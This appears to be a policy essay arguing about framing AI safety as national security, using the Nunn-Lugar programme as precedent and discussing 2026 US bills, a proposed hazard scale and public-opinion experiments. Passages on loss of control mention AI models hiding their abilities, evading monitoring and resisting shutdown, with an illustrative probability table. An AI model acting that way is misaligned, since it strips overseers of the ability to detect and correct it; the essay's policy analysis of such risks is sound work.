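In 1991, the collapsing Soviet Union had about 30,000 nuclear weapons spread across its territory and could barely pay the people guarding them. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin, who chaired the two armed services committees, proposed spending $1 billion of the defence budget to help. They withdrew the plan after their colleagues objected to foreign aid during a recession. Nunn tried again that November with Republican Senator Richard Lugar. They presented the money as protection for Americans, and the Senate approved it 86 to 8.

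The programme started slowly. The law let the Pentagon use up to $400 million, but the money had to come out of its other programmes, and some of the authority lapsed before officials used it. Congress later attached conditions, including a yearly certification that Russia was committed to its arms control agreements. In 2002 the Bush administration would not give that certification, and new projects stopped for months. The Pentagon also spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of Russian rocket fuel, then learned that Russia had already used the fuel to launch satellites.

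The programme nevertheless achieved a lot. Over two decades it helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 long-range missiles. Ukraine, which had inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, gave up its weapons by 1996, as did Kazakhstan and Belarus, though diplomacy and promises to Ukraine also contributed. The programme ended in its original form in 2013, after Russia declined to renew the agreement.

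The Nunn-Lugar programme suggests that national security framing need not lead to rivalry. American senators used that framing to fund safety work in a country the United States had spent forty years preparing to fight. The programme also covered dangers that didn't depend on Russian hostility, such as theft by insiders and poorly guarded weapons stores. In AI, the United States could similarly help China improve its methods for containing and aligning models, on the grounds that a Chinese model out of control would endanger Americans too.

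The circumstances for Nunn-Lugar were unusually good, however. Russia was poor, wanted the money and was no longer in an arms race with the United States. China has money and its own AI industry, and an American senator would find it harder to argue for helping a competitor whose models are only months behind. Nunn-Lugar shows that security framing can support cooperation with a weakened rival, which is easier than cooperating with a strong one.

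### Loss of control on a hazard scale

Congress has begun to use "security" to cover more than misuse. In 2024 four senators, including Mitt Romney and Angus King, proposed oversight of frontier AI. In a statement published by King's office, Romney said the aim was to stop "foreign adversaries and bad actors from misusing" it. Two and a half years later, a new House caucus on AI safety named loss of control alongside misuse and threats to national security. Seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans (Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

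A House bill would give the Homeland Security secretary the power to slow or shut down a dangerous model. According to a news story on Representative Ted Lieu's website, the possible triggers include loss of control, attempts by an AI to hide its abilities or evade shutdown, and conduct that kills at least ten people.

Companies also use the broader meaning. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists alignment among threats to national security, alongside cyberattacks and biological misuse.

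Security framing made this easier, but the break-in at Hugging Face, which the caucus's founders cited, probably mattered more. The break-in was a failure of control that looked like a cyberattack, so people who had worried only about hackers had a reason to care about it.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which appeared in November 2026, goes furthest in joining the two. The document names no author, so it is hard to tell who stands behind it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes three things:

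1. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a common hazard scale within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require certain safeguards.
2. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to models and buildings, and check the safeguards while the models were being built.
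3. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would have to pass independent tests, and companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties.

The scale is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the CDC's biosafety levels. Including loss of control in it would be a real gain, since a company would have to add safeguards even if it had no reason to expect an attacker. But the examiners' task is narrower than the scale. They would check that safeguards match a model's risk and protect the model "from theft and misuse". Matching safeguards to risk could include alignment, but the text names only theft and misuse, and overworked examiners would probably start with those.

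Loss of control also fits badly on a single scale. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) argues that it occurs only when a model has a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring, all at once. Suppose each of these has a probability, and that they are independent, so that multiplying them gives the risk. The numbers here are invented:

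| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Capability to do harm | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Evades monitoring | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All three | 0.0009 | 0.036 |

Model B is 40 times as likely to get out of control, yet a scale based on capability would put model A at the higher level. Nuclear regulators don't have this problem, because plutonium has no motives. The agencies could also measure motive and evasion separately, but they would first have to agree on how. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal, notes that evaluators have no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or weapons capability. Six months is a short time to develop them. If the scale is rushed, its levels for hacking might be carefully defined while those for loss of control are little more than guesses.

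### Experiments on public opinion

Politicians evidently believe that security arguments persuade other politicians. There is less evidence about how these arguments affect the public. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and randomly assigned them texts about an AI arms race with China. Some read that the United States had to stay ahead, some that a race could lead to war, and some that both countries shared a common humanity. A control group read none of these arguments. Respondents then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China.

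The nationalist and common-humanity texts had no significant effect. People who read about the danger of war supported cooperation more than military investment, while the other groups supported both about equally. Support for cooperation and support for military investment were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so people who wanted cooperation were almost as likely as anyone else to want a military buildup.

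Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found larger effects, but on a different question. In three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, some people read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This counts against the fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms.

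Both results can be true, because a headline may frighten people without changing what they want the government to do. Neither experiment compared a security argument for regulating AI with a safety argument for the same rule. A better experiment would describe the same proposed law to three groups and justify it by citing terrorists to one, China to another and loss of control to the third. Some weeks later, all three would read that the law was helping China catch up. Measuring support before and after they read this would show which argument won the most support and which argument's support lasted.

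### Support that can turn against restraint

The second half of that experiment is relevant to the main objection to the case for security framing. If officials test models to stay ahead of China, they have a reason to stop testing whenever it slows American companies down. The support that safety campaigners gained by talking about a rival would then help their opponents.

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz cited the race with China when he led the Senate campaign for the ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. But *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he joined a bipartisan AI safety bill and described it as a response to biological or nuclear threats. His use of China to oppose rules and mass-casualty weapons to support them fits the race models, and it gives campaigners who want restraint good reason to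 talk about terrorists and accidents rather than China.

Many politicians want both to compete with China on AI and to regulate it. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Hickenlooper favours racing China while regulating frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes. Most people in Zhang and Dafoe's survey would have seen no contradiction. The two goals conflict only when a safety test delays an American model while a Chinese one is catching up, and then a politician has to choose between them.

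Senator Budd's letter of 26 June shows how someone who argues from rivalry can get only part of what they ask for. Budd urged the White House to let the US centre publish again, writing that open findings help researchers and companies, and praising the centre for exposing security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, presented the request as a way to keep America's competitive edge. The centre's later model assessments covered only Chinese systems, which satisfies the part of Budd's case that concerned China, though there is no evidence that the letter caused this. The letter doesn't mention misalignment, so it would not have obliged the centre to publish findings about that.

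Security language can also end a discussion too early. In *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, Kristoffersen (2026) cautions that "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about difficult policy choices. An official who decides that AI is a cyber problem is already inclined to assign it to a cyber agency.

So far, though, the support has held. By early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues point out that none would override stronger state laws. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model could be released. Another, the SAFE AI Act, is among the most comprehensive proposals in Congress. It comes partly from Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, who had introduced the ATOMIC Act, a narrow bill on nuclear risk,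 a few months earlier. The summer's incidents may explain their move to a broader bill better than the nuclear bill does, but introducing the narrow bill at least didn't end their interest in the subject.

None of the three bills is law, and the argument about China will be most effective when one comes close to passing. If Congress acts, a statute should last longer than the May agreements, which are voluntary. Nunn-Lugar survived two decades of hostile amendments because it was written into law and had its own funding. For alignment, much will depend on whether the law requires the regulator to test what models do on their own.
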